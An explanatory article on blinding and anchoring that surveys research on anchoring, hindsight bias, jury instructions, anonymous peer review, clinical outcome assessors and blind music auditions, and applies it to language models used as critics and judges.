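# Blinding and anchoring: how to keep AI feedback on creative and technical work unbiased

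## What blinding and anchoring are, and why ignoring a fact is hard

Blinding means withholding information from a judge so that it cannot affect the judgement. Orchestras do it when they audition players behind a screen. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to shift toward a number or opinion that the judge has already seen. Psychologists have studied anchoring in people for half a century. Both now matter for artificial intelligence too, because language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users) judge a growing share of the work that people and other models produce.

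Someone sends a short story to an AI critic, meaning a language model that scores, ranks or comments on a piece of work. They include the author's name, the note "I wrote this", and a score of 2.5 out of 5 from an earlier reading. Which of these three should affect the verdict?

If the question is how good the story is, the name seems easy to dismiss, since a different name would not change the text. The note shows that the user has a stake in the answer, which may be a reason to phrase criticism kindly, but a weak scene is equally weak whoever wrote it. It is harder to decide whether to ignore the earlier score. If a careful reader gave it to this same draft, it is evidence about the draft. If the author has since rewritten the ending, the 2.5 applies to a different text. And if the author wanted a second opinion, a verdict that relies on the first one is of little use, even if the first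 one was right.

### Blinding and its baseline

*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) treats blinding as a form of deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to seek available information. Besides the audition screen, its examples include laws that forbid employers to require photographs with job applications. Another example shows that whether to withhold a fact depends on the question being decided. American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record out of the proceedings that determine guilt, but the record plays a crucial part in sentencing.

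In single-anonymous academic review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-anonymous review, neither side knows who the other is. (The older terms are single-blind and double-blind.) Only double-anonymous review blinds the judge to the author's identity, which is the kind of blinding that matters for the short story. Single-anonymous review protects reviewers from an author's displeasure.

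To measure how a piece of information affects a judgement, you need a blind baseline, which is the judgement the same judge would give without that information. This is hard to get from people because a reader who has seen the author's name cannot unsee it, so experimenters usually show the name to one group, hide it from another and compare the averages. With a language model, anyone can get the baseline by running the model again on a copy of the submission without the name. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) points out that this makes it possible to identify bias in a single decision by a model, which cannot be done for a single decision by a person.

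### What an AI critic produces

An AI critic can return a score, a choice between two works, or written comments, and an outside influence affects each differently. A score can drift by a few tenths of a point. A slight influence changes a choice between two stories only if they were close to begin with. In comments, the influence may appear as gentler wording or an unmentioned flaw, which is harder to measure because there is no number to compare. A score can also become a yes-or-no decision. If a publisher accepts every story that scores 4 or more, a drift of two tenths can change the decision only for stories near that cutoff.

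Writers and programmers ask AI critics for feedback on drafts and code, and some teachers and peer reviewers use them to grade work and assess papers. Much of this judging happens inside other software, where people don't see it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) lists several such uses: critics moderate content, decide whether a draft needs another round of revision, and supply the scores for preference learning, in which developers train a model towards the outputs that a judge rates highly. Because those scores act as the reward signal, a critic that favours the wrong things can pass the fault on to every model that developers train with it.

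### The wheel of fortune

In the standard demonstration of anchoring, published in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of the participants. The participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% among those who saw it land on 65.

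A simple ratio expresses the strength of the pull. The two anchors lay 55 points apart and the two medians 20 points apart:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel made no difference, and an index of 1 that estimates moved as far as the wheel did. Here the estimates moved a little over a third of the distance between the anchors. If the same index held for the short story, an earlier score of 4.5 instead of 2.5 would raise the new score by about 0.7 points. This only illustrates the scale, since a critic reading fiction may not behave like a student guessing about the membership of the United Nations. The index also compares only the two anchored groups, and the article gives no figure for people who made the estimate without a wheel, so we can't tell whether the high number or the low one had more effect.

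Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the value in front of them, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Carelessness does not seem to fully explain the effect, because paying participants for accuracy did not reduce it. People can also produce the starting value themselves. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result. A reader's impression of a story's first page might act as an anchor in a similar way, and blinding does not protect against an anchor that the judge forms from the work itself.

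The number on the wheel was worthless as evidence, so any influence it had was clearly an error. But an earlier score of 2.5 may be informative, so a verdict that moves towards it is not automatically mistaken. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore drew the earlier scores in their experiments at random, so that any movement towards them would be an error.

### Knowing a fact and setting it aside

A judge who can see the name and the earlier score but is told to disregard them has to work out what the verdict would have been without them, and people are poor at this. Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened, gives some idea why.

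In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes, giving a British victory 33.8% on average. Another group read the same passage with a final sentence reporting that the British had won, and gave a British victory 57.2%. Each group had twenty students, and this gap was the largest in the experiment. Across four such stories and 24 reported outcomes, most of them false, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

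The reported outcome also changed how people read the rest of the passage. Participants rated how relevant each detail was to the outcome on a seven-point scale. Readers who knew of no outcome rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28, while readers who believed that the British had won rated it at 5.78. Even a well-meaning judge can't subtract the effect of the outcome at the end, because knowing the outcome has already changed how the judge weighs the evidence. If something similar happens with the short story, a reader who has seen the 2.5 may consider the slow opening more of a fault than they otherwise would.

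Some of this could be reasonable learning, as Fischhoff concedes, since the result of a war contains information about its causes. A second experiment therefore asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this work, with mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed.

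When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not effectively eliminate its influence. Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason for the ruling.

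*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) tested how well mock jurors could disregard inadmissible evidence. The jurors listened online to a recording of a deliberately ambiguous theft case. The reported odds imply that about 56% convicted when there was no inadmissible evidence, and about 94% when they also heard an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. When the judge told jurors to disregard the wiretap, about 82% convicted, so the instruction removed roughly a third of the wiretap's effect. In two other versions, about 75% convicted. One warned jurors that disregarding what they had heard would be difficult and asked them to make an effort. The other offered them 50 cents for matching the majority verdict of people who had never heard the wiretap.

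That last version is the most interesting because it paid people to reproduce a blind baseline, and they still could not do it reliably. Jurors may be unwilling, rather than unable, to ignore a confession, since it is good evidence of guilt and some people may think it wrong to acquit a thief on a technicality. The bonus makes this less likely to be the full explanation, though 50 cents is a small incentive to go against one's sense of justice. Unwillingness is also a less plausible explanation when the fact to ignore is an author's name on a short story, since few readers would defend the name as evidence about the prose.

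Telling people to ignore a fact can also increase its influence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) recounts a finding from the 1950s that mock jurors awarded higher damages when a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance than when they heard about it without objection. The paper discusses two explanations. Trying to suppress a thought can make a person more sensitive to it when other demands already strain their attention, and people sometimes resist an order that seems to limit their freedom to decide. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) describes a more basic difficulty. An expert has to process information to recognise it as irrelevant, and by then it may already have shaped the expert's beliefs.

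Still, not every forbidden fact has an effect. Engel and colleagues expected a defendant's earlier convictions to bias jurors but, after several attempts, found no sign that they did. In the second study by Sandberg and colleagues, with 624 mock jurors and a murder case, a prior conviction made no significant difference either. Nor did the judge's instruction, but that is weak evidence about whether such instructions work, because there was no measurable effect to remove. It therefore makes sense to measure whether a fact sways a particular evaluator before trying to hide it.

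Language models, like people, have difficulty ignoring a biasing fact. Christian and Mazor found that instructing models to ignore such a fact did not offset its effect and occasionally backfired.

### Bias and noise

An AI critic can give the same story different scores on different readings, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This scatter is called noise. Bias is a systematic shift in one direction. Suppose that two critics each read the short story five times without the earlier score and five times with it. The scores are invented and appear in ascending order.

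| Critic and condition | Five scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A, earlier score hidden | 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Critic A, earlier score of 2.5 shown | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Critic B, earlier score hidden | 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Critic B, earlier score of 2.5 shown | 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 3.5 |

Critic A's scores have little noise but a bias of −0.4, while Critic B's have a lot of noise but no bias from the earlier score. An author who got a single reading might well prefer Critic A, because its scores all fall within 0.6 of the unanchored average and Critic B's can be off by a full point.

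The two faults need different remedies. Averaging reduces noise. The typical error of an average of *n* independent readings is the standard deviation of one reading divided by the square root of *n*. Critic B's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.79, so an average of 25 readings would have a typical error of about 0.16. Averaging doesn't correct Critic A, whose anchored scores would still centre on 3.1 after a thousand readings. Blinding removes that 0.4 bias but doesn't reduce the scatter.

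Noise also makes bias harder to detect. Someone who ran Critic B once without the earlier score and once with it might get 4.0 and then 3.0 and conclude that the anchor lowered the score by a whole point, when some or all of the difference could be noise. An anchor can sometimes help with noise even as it introduces bias. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters calibrate when individual ratings were noisy.

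An average over many stories can also hide a shift. Suppose a famous name raises one story's score by half a point and lowers another's by half a point. Both scores depend on the name, but the average signed shift is zero because the two changes cancel. The average absolute shift, which ignores direction, is half a point.

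## What hiding the author does to expert review of papers, code and coursework

Most of the evidence on hiding authors' names comes from peer review of academic papers. Charles Fox, an ecologist who led one of the largest trials, wrote for LSE (2023) that single-anonymous review, in which reviewers know who the authors are, is still the most common in most disciplines. He attributed this partly to tradition and partly to doubts that the benefits of hiding authors' names outweigh the drawbacks.

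The trials that bear on those doubts measure different things. Some test whether a name changes a paper's score. Others test whether hiding names narrows the gap between groups of authors, such as men and women or people from rich and poor countries. A few try to test whether reviewers judge more accurately without names, for example by checking how often the papers they rejected were later cited. If a famous name raises a paper's score by a point, that doesn't show that the lower score is the right one.

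### One paper under different names

In 2014 and 2015, Kanu Okike and colleagues tested whether authors' names affect peer review by sending the same made-up manuscript to many reviewers at an orthopaedics journal. Some reviewers saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and the rest saw no names. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not.

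Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, which includes an interview with Okike, reports that the groups had 62 and 57 reviewers. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 33 percentage points. Reviewers who saw the names also graded the methods, results and other qualities about one point higher on a ten-point scale.

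Okike's team had planted five subtle errors in the manuscript to check what the reviewers missed. Reviewers in both groups found fewer than one on average, so finding more of the planted errors doesn't explain why the blinded reviewers were stricter. This is only weak evidence that blinding leaves accuracy unchanged, because reviewers found so few of the errors that the test couldn't distinguish careful readers from careless ones.

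The trial also had no version with unknown authors, so it could not show how reviewers treat unfamiliar names. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a real paper by two people of very different standing. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at the same university, so affiliation gave neither an advantage, and no draft was online for reviewers to find.

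The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison covers 313 reports from people who accepted an invitation that named no author. They then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody, and made these recommendations (percentages are rounded):

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
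|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Compared with showing no name, showing the name of the laureate, Smith, helped the paper, while showing the unknown name hurt it. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also answered all six questions about the paper's qualities more favorably, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate, even though the data and figures were the same in every version. Fischhoff's students similarly reread a passage in light of a reported outcome. Huber and colleagues think it unlikely that reviewers were trying to please Smith, because he would not learn who they were.

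Names also affected who agreed to review. Among people who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted knowing that the paper was Inoua's were milder judges. In ordinary single-anonymous review, where reviewers see the name from the start, their mildness partly offset the harm from his name. His disadvantage against the anonymous version was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

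So the 65% rejection rate measures the effect of Inoua's name on reviewers who did not choose to read his work, and is somewhat higher than he would face in practice. It also comes from one paper and an extreme pair of authors, who are among the researchers reporting the experiment. A shorter account, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, describes the same trial, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

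### Trials with ordinary submissions

Few submissions come from Nobel laureates or past presidents of a national academy. To find out how blinding affects everyone else, researchers have to study the papers a journal or conference normally receives.

From 2019 to 2022, the journal *Functional Ecology* tested the effect of hiding authors' identities. Authors submitted anonymised papers, and the journal added a title page with their details to a random half. Of 3,739 submissions, 1,432 went to reviewers. Fox and colleagues published the results in 2023 in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*. According to the British Ecological Society's summary, *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*, papers with visible names did better if the first author lived in a richer country or one with higher English proficiency. When names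 were hidden, outcomes were similar across these groups. Hiding names made no difference to the gaps between men and women. The society, which publishes the journal, then decided to make double-anonymous review mandatory at its journals.

This is evidence about fairness between groups. The journal chose at random which papers would carry names, so the names probably explain any difference between the two halves in the effect of a paper's origin.

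Hilda Bastian, who has studied peer review and held editorial roles at several journals, is less confident in the result. In PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, she notes that all three researchers were editors of the journal, that she could find no plan registered in advance, and that a trial meant to last two years ran for three. The researchers' main measure of success also combined invitations to revise, which nearly always led to publication, with rejections that allowed a new version, which led to publication much less often. For one measure of prestige, the effect of hiding names was statistically significant only when the researchers combined these two decisions.

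Bastian also objects that hiding names from reviewers does nothing about the editors' earlier decisions. The editors were more likely to send a paper to reviewers if its authors came from an advantaged country. The finding on gender is also uncertain, because the researchers used software to infer each first author's gender from the name. Bastian still concludes that hiding names appeared to reduce prestige bias after the first round of review at this journal, but she questions how large the effect was and whether it changed which papers the journal eventually published.

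Bastian calls this by far the biggest randomised trial of its kind at a journal, but her list of ten trials omits an older one of similar size. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, describe an experiment in which Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to be reviewed with or without the authors' names. Hiding names made no significant difference to acceptance rates for authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. So did authors from abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the result from *Functional Ecology*. Women did slightly better when names were hidden, but the difference could easily have been chance.

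Other studies of real work are just as hard to reconcile. Sun and colleagues cite a trial at a computer science conference where visible names helped famous authors and prestigious institutions. They also cite another trial where the more productive authors scored higher when reviewers could not see their names. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looked at 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers were underrepresented where reviewers could see names. The conferences chose their own policies, though, so those that showed names may have differed from the rest in other ways that affect newcomers.

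For gender and race, the effects are often small or absent. Williams, in *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, reports an experiment in which experts reviewed real grant proposals with the applicants' names changed. The rankings did not differ meaningfully by race or gender. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* found that blinding reduced bias based on institutional prestige in the review of applications for a young investigators' award. The earlier research on gender that it surveys had mixed results. Blinding reduced bias in some studies and had no effect in others, and in one study the reviews with names were less biased.

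### A conference before and after blinding

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, switched from single- to double-anonymous review in 2018. Because ICLR publishes its reviews, Sun and colleagues could compare submissions from before and after the switch, 5,027 in total. They measured an author's prestige by citations.

The team found no significant change when they used a model that assumed a steady relation between prestige and score. When they instead divided each year's papers into thirds by prestige, scores for the top third were lower in 2018 than in 2017, while scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly. As a check, they compared 2018 with 2019, two years in which reviewers saw no names, and found no such difference. The result is plausible, but the effect appeared only in the second analysis, and other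 things about the conference may have changed between 2017 and 2018.

The lower scores did not lead to fewer acceptances. ICLR accepted about half of its submissions by the researchers' definition, and many papers by prestigious authors were good enough to be accepted without a boost to their scores.

Reviewers also disagreed more when names were hidden. Information Matters' *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2022), a later summary by the same researchers, calls the overall lesson "arguably disappointing" because of this disagreement and because the effect on prestige bias was small. But more disagreement is not necessarily a loss. Reviewers who all give a paper extra credit for its famous author will agree, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Without the name, they have to judge the paper itself, which is harder.

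ICLR may have reduced prestige bias more by changing its rating scale than by hiding authors' names. In 2020 it replaced a ten-point scale with one that had only four possible scores, and the link between prestige and acceptance weakened significantly. A reviewer who slightly favors a famous author can raise a 6 to a 7 on a ten-point scale, but can't make such a small change with only four scores.

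### Each submission reviewed both ways

Comparing different papers, or different years, always leaves some doubt about whether the papers were equally good. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, avoided this problem by having each submission reviewed both with and without the authors' names. They studied 530 submissions to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), the team recruited over 100 reviewers and randomly chose half to see the authors' names. Each submission had at least three reviewers from each half.

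Reviewers who could see names favoured submissions with senior co-authors and rated Asian first authors lower, relative to White ones, than blinded reviewers did. Male first authors scored slightly higher than female ones under both systems, and blinding widened the gap. Blinded reviewers couldn't have favoured men's names, so perhaps the men's submissions differed in some way that reviewers liked, and reviewers who saw a woman's name made some allowance. An earlier version, *Blinded versus unblinded review*, suggests that blinding may stop reviewers from considering that an author belongs to an underrepresented group.

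These differences are small. The study's supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, reports that blinding shifted the gap between Asian and White first authors by about 0.17 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.33. After correction for multiple comparisons, blinding had no statistically significant effect on the gaps by gender, race or seniority. The researchers preferred to estimate the size of the effects rather than rely on such tests.

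The supplement also compares the submissions each system would have chosen if the conference had given its 108 talks to the top scorers. Reviewers who saw names would have chosen 19 submissions with Asian first authors, and blinded reviewers 29. For women the figures are 35 with names and 39 without, so by this measure blinding helped women slightly, the opposite of what the average ratings suggest. The gender result is therefore too unstable to count for or against blinding.

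When reviewers saw names, an increase of one standard deviation in the prestige of the first author's institution was associated with an increase of 0.27 standard deviations in the rating. When they didn't see names, the increase was 0.18, about two-thirds as large. The association that remained after blinding could mean that people at prestigious institutions submitted better work, or that reviewers guessed who they were. Without the blind baseline, someone might have attributed the full 0.27 to bias.

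Pleskac says in UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) that differences between individual reviewers mattered far more than whether they saw names. Only 40% of the submissions rated highest under blinded review were also among the highest under unblinded review. Picking 108 talks at random under each system would have produced an overlap of about 20%. Much of the disagreement is noise that would probably have appeared between two blinded panels too.

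### Whether reviewers judge better without names

In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), McNutt and colleagues tested whether blinding improves reviews. They took 127 consecutive manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, sent each to two reviewers, and removed the authors' and institutions' names from one copy. The blinded reviews scored 3.5 for quality on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for the unblinded reviews. The trial did not test whether better reviews helped editors make better decisions.

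Later trials did not consistently repeat this result. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined trials covering 1,024 manuscripts and estimated that blinding improves review quality by 0.12 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from −0.12 to 0.36, so blinding might make reviews slightly worse or noticeably better. The effect on rejections was even less clear. In trials covering 564 manuscripts, blinding reduced the odds of a recommendation to reject by an estimated 23%, but the interval ran from a 61% reduction to a 50% increase. By contrast, blinded reviewers were harsher in the experiments with famous names. The older trials used ordinary manuscripts, and most of their authors were not famous, so they had no such advantage to lose when their names were hidden.

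Citations are another way to check accuracy. Sun and colleagues reasoned that if blinding helps reviewers recognise weak papers, the papers they reject should be cited less. The papers that ICLR rejected in 2018, after the switch, did receive fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017. This is the most direct sign in any of these studies that blinding improved decisions.

The finding could still have other explanations. When the policy changed, the share of papers that authors posted online after the conference's decision rose from 12% in 2017 to 55% in 2018. Because of this shift, the researchers did not compare the citations of accepted papers, but it may have affected rejected papers too, for instance if people who post early also promote their work more. Early citations are also a poor measure of originality. The researchers acknowledge that blinded reviewers may have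 been harsher on novel work, which often takes longer to gain recognition.

Pleskac and colleagues found no such advantage for blinding. Ratings from both systems predicted eventual publication about equally well. Among submissions accepted as talks, neither system's ratings predicted how good the talk was or how many people attended. Seeing names did not improve reviewers' predictions, as it should have if seniority or reputation were useful information about the work.

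### Assessors in clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in much more depth. In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor judges how a patient is doing after treatment. An assessor who knows which patients got the new drug may see improvement where there is none, so many trials hide this information from assessors.

Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, reviewed research on how much blinding assessors matters. When studies combined objective and subjective outcomes, trials with and without blinded assessors reported almost the same benefits (ratio of odds ratios 1.01, where 1 means no difference). But for subjective outcomes on a continuous scale, such as ratings of severity, assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40).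 If blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.50, unblinded assessors would report about 0.73.

It makes sense that knowing the treatment has more influence where there is more room for interpretation, but some of the contrast between the two figures may come from the method of comparison rather than the type of outcome. The studies behind the 1.01 compared separate trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. The 0.23 comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors measured the same outcome, a design much better able to detect bias.

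A newer review also suggests that the overall effect may not be negligible. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined 12 studies covering 1,579 trials and got a ratio of 0.82, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.96. When they used only comparisons within the same trial, the ratio was 0.86. They rated the first estimate as low-certainty evidence and the second as moderate. The one study that adjusted for other features of the trials found no clear difference, but it was small.

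### Code and coursework

Reviewing a paper is more like rating the severity of an illness than counting deaths, because two competent people can read the same methods and disagree. Code review is partly objective, since a program passes or fails its automated tests whoever wrote it, but a reviewer also has to judge whether the code is clear and the approach sensible.

Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, hid authors' identities in 5,217 code reviews by 300 professional engineers at Google to study the practice's effects on engineering work as well as its potential to reduce bias. Reviewers could often guess which colleague had written the code, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens when a company adopts anonymous review than of how engineers would judge code by someone they could not identify.

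Anonymous marking of coursework usually means that the teacher sees a candidate number instead of a name. The peer review trials are a loose guide to its effects, because a reviewer may know an author only by reputation, while a teacher may have taught the student for months and remember their earlier marks. The clinical evidence suggests that anonymity should matter little for a multiple-choice test, where the answer key decides the mark, and more for an essay. But this is an inference from how doctors assess patients, and it doesn't show how large the effect on essay marks would be.

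### The case for hiding names

Authors' names affect reviews strongly when a paper carries a very famous name, but the effects are small or inconsistent across the ordinary range of authors. Hiding names is therefore unlikely to change acceptance decisions much, and there is little evidence that it makes scores more accurate. The case for blinding rests more on the lack of evidence that names help reviewers. Pleskac and colleagues still recommend anonymous review after their mixed results, because showing reviewers the names risked favouring some authors and did not make the ratings reliable or accurate enough to justify that risk.

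## What hiding the source does to judgements of music, wine, art and writing

A peer reviewer can check a paper's methods and data. Judges of music, wine and fiction rely more on their own response, which a name or a price can shape. It is also harder to say which facts they should ignore. A violinist's sex doesn't change how a concerto sounds, but a reader may reasonably care whether a poet writing about grief has ever lost anyone.

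### Auditions behind a screen

Until the 1970s, music directors of major American orchestras largely picked their own players, mostly male students of a few teachers. Orchestras then began to advertise openings widely and to put a screen between the candidate and the jury. Some also laid carpet to muffle footsteps that could reveal a candidate's sex.

Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, tested whether the screen helped women, using records of 309 auditions at eight orchestras from the late 1950s to 1995. In the simplest comparison, women did slightly worse relative to men in blind auditions than in the others. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had attracted more women, including weaker players, though they could not show this directly. They therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table gives the share who advanced, or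 won in the final, and the number of appearances behind each figure.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |

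The study is famous for the claim that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning a final severalfold. The 50% is roughly the increase from 19.3% to 28.6%. The figures for the finals come from four women's wins with a screen and two without.

After adjusting for the year, the instrument and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen improved women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in those preliminary rounds and 33 points in finals. Their standard errors imply plausible ranges of about −2 to 24 points and −2 to 69 points. In semifinals, they estimated that the screen reduced women's relative chances by 24 points. They suggested that juries who could see the candidates may have deliberately advanced women at that stage. Over a whole audition, they estimated that the screen raised a woman's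 relative chance of being hired by about 1 point, with a range from −1.4 to 3.7. Fewer than 3% of candidates won an audition, so even a 1-point increase would matter, but the data can't establish that there was one.

Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large errors and the contrary semifinal result in their abstract, but many who retold the study did not mention them. Jonatan Pallesen argued in a blog post, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, that the study contains no statistically significant evidence that screens help women. Only one p-value in the regressions for separate rounds is below the usual cutoff of 0.05. It is 0.042, and it rises to 0.33 after a correction for eight tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Reason quotes, called the results "not very impressive at all" and could not work out where the 50% came from. Goldin replied, in The Japan Times' *blind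 auditions help women succeed* (2019), that the figure came from people who had taken both kinds of audition and that it applied only to certain stages.

The critics are right that the effect is uncertain, but the range of plausible effects includes large benefits as well as zero. The study offers weak evidence that screens helped women in some rounds. It does not support the popular claim that a screen made women 50% more likely to get the job.

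Whether screens help women may depend on the instrument. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,339 performances from auditions at 13 French orchestras, where men dominate some instruments and women others. Their model implies that on an instrument with 10% women, a woman's odds of passing a round were about 1.5 times a man's behind a screen, but only about half a man's when the jury could see the players. On an instrument with 75% women, the pattern reversed, and men were at a disadvantage when the jury could see them. The researchers think that players who persist with an unusual instrument for their sex tend to be better, and that juries who can see these players underrate them.

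If that is right, the effects could largely cancel out in an average across all instruments. But the orchestras did not assign screens at random, and the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

The juries' task was to choose the best player, and sex is irrelevant to that. Goldin and Rouse also found that women took leave about as often as men (0.067 leaves a year against 0.061, a difference that could easily be chance) and stayed about as long. An orchestra hiring a colleague for decades therefore had little reason to prefer men on those grounds.

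### Judging musicians by eye

Besides a player's sex, the screen hides posture, gesture and dress, which also affect judges. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 1,298 participants, in which adding video to the sound shifted ratings of performances by about half a standard deviation.

In the best-known experiments, published in 2013, Chia-Jung Tsay played people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten classical music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In one experiment, 106 people with little experience of classical music picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video and 25.5% from sound alone. In another, 35 professional musicians managed 46.6% and 20.5%. In a separate experiment, novices given both video and sound did about as well as chance, at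 35.4%.

Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) used nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and found a weaker effect, with 38.7% correct from silent video. With new clips shown in pairs, people who watched silent video scored 51.1%, where chance was 50%. When the researchers paired winners with musicians eliminated in earlier rounds, people who heard only the sound picked the winner 68.4% of the time. So people can hear a difference in quality when it is large enough. Discussing Tsay's work, The Conversation similarly suggested that people may fall back on looks when the choice is hard.

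Vogt and colleagues then ran a new test with 104 people and clips from the semifinals of four violin competitions, matched for the music played and the camera angle. Participants picked the winner 50.5% of the time from silent video, 35.1% from sound alone and 38.0% from video with sound. So the effect isn't limited to Tsay's clips, though it evidently varies with the clips people see.

In all these experiments, the "correct" answer is the performer the original jury chose, and that jury could see the performers. Silent video might predict the winner because appearance swayed the jury, or because people who play better also move with more conviction. A competition judged from behind a screen would help separate these explanations. Whether the jury should have ignored what it saw depends on what the prize is for. Movement is arguably part of a concert, since the audience will watch it, but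 it adds nothing to an audio recording.

### Stradivari and modern violins

In *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2014), ten renowned soloists tried twelve violins without knowing which was which. Six chose a new violin to replace their own for a hypothetical concert tour. The soloists did no better than chance at guessing which violins were old, though many musicians believe that violins by Antonio Stradivari and other old Italian makers have qualities that new instruments lack.

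Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, then tested whether old violins sound better from the seats. They compared three new violins with three by Stradivari before 55 listeners near Paris, and repeated the test in New York with 82 listeners and a partly different set of violins. Soloists in modified welders' goggles played each pair behind a screen that let the sound through. Listeners in both halls judged that the new violins projected better, meaning their sound carried further, and the New York audience also preferred them. In Paris, 39 listeners guessed the age of seven violins and were right in 122 of 273 guesses (44.7%).

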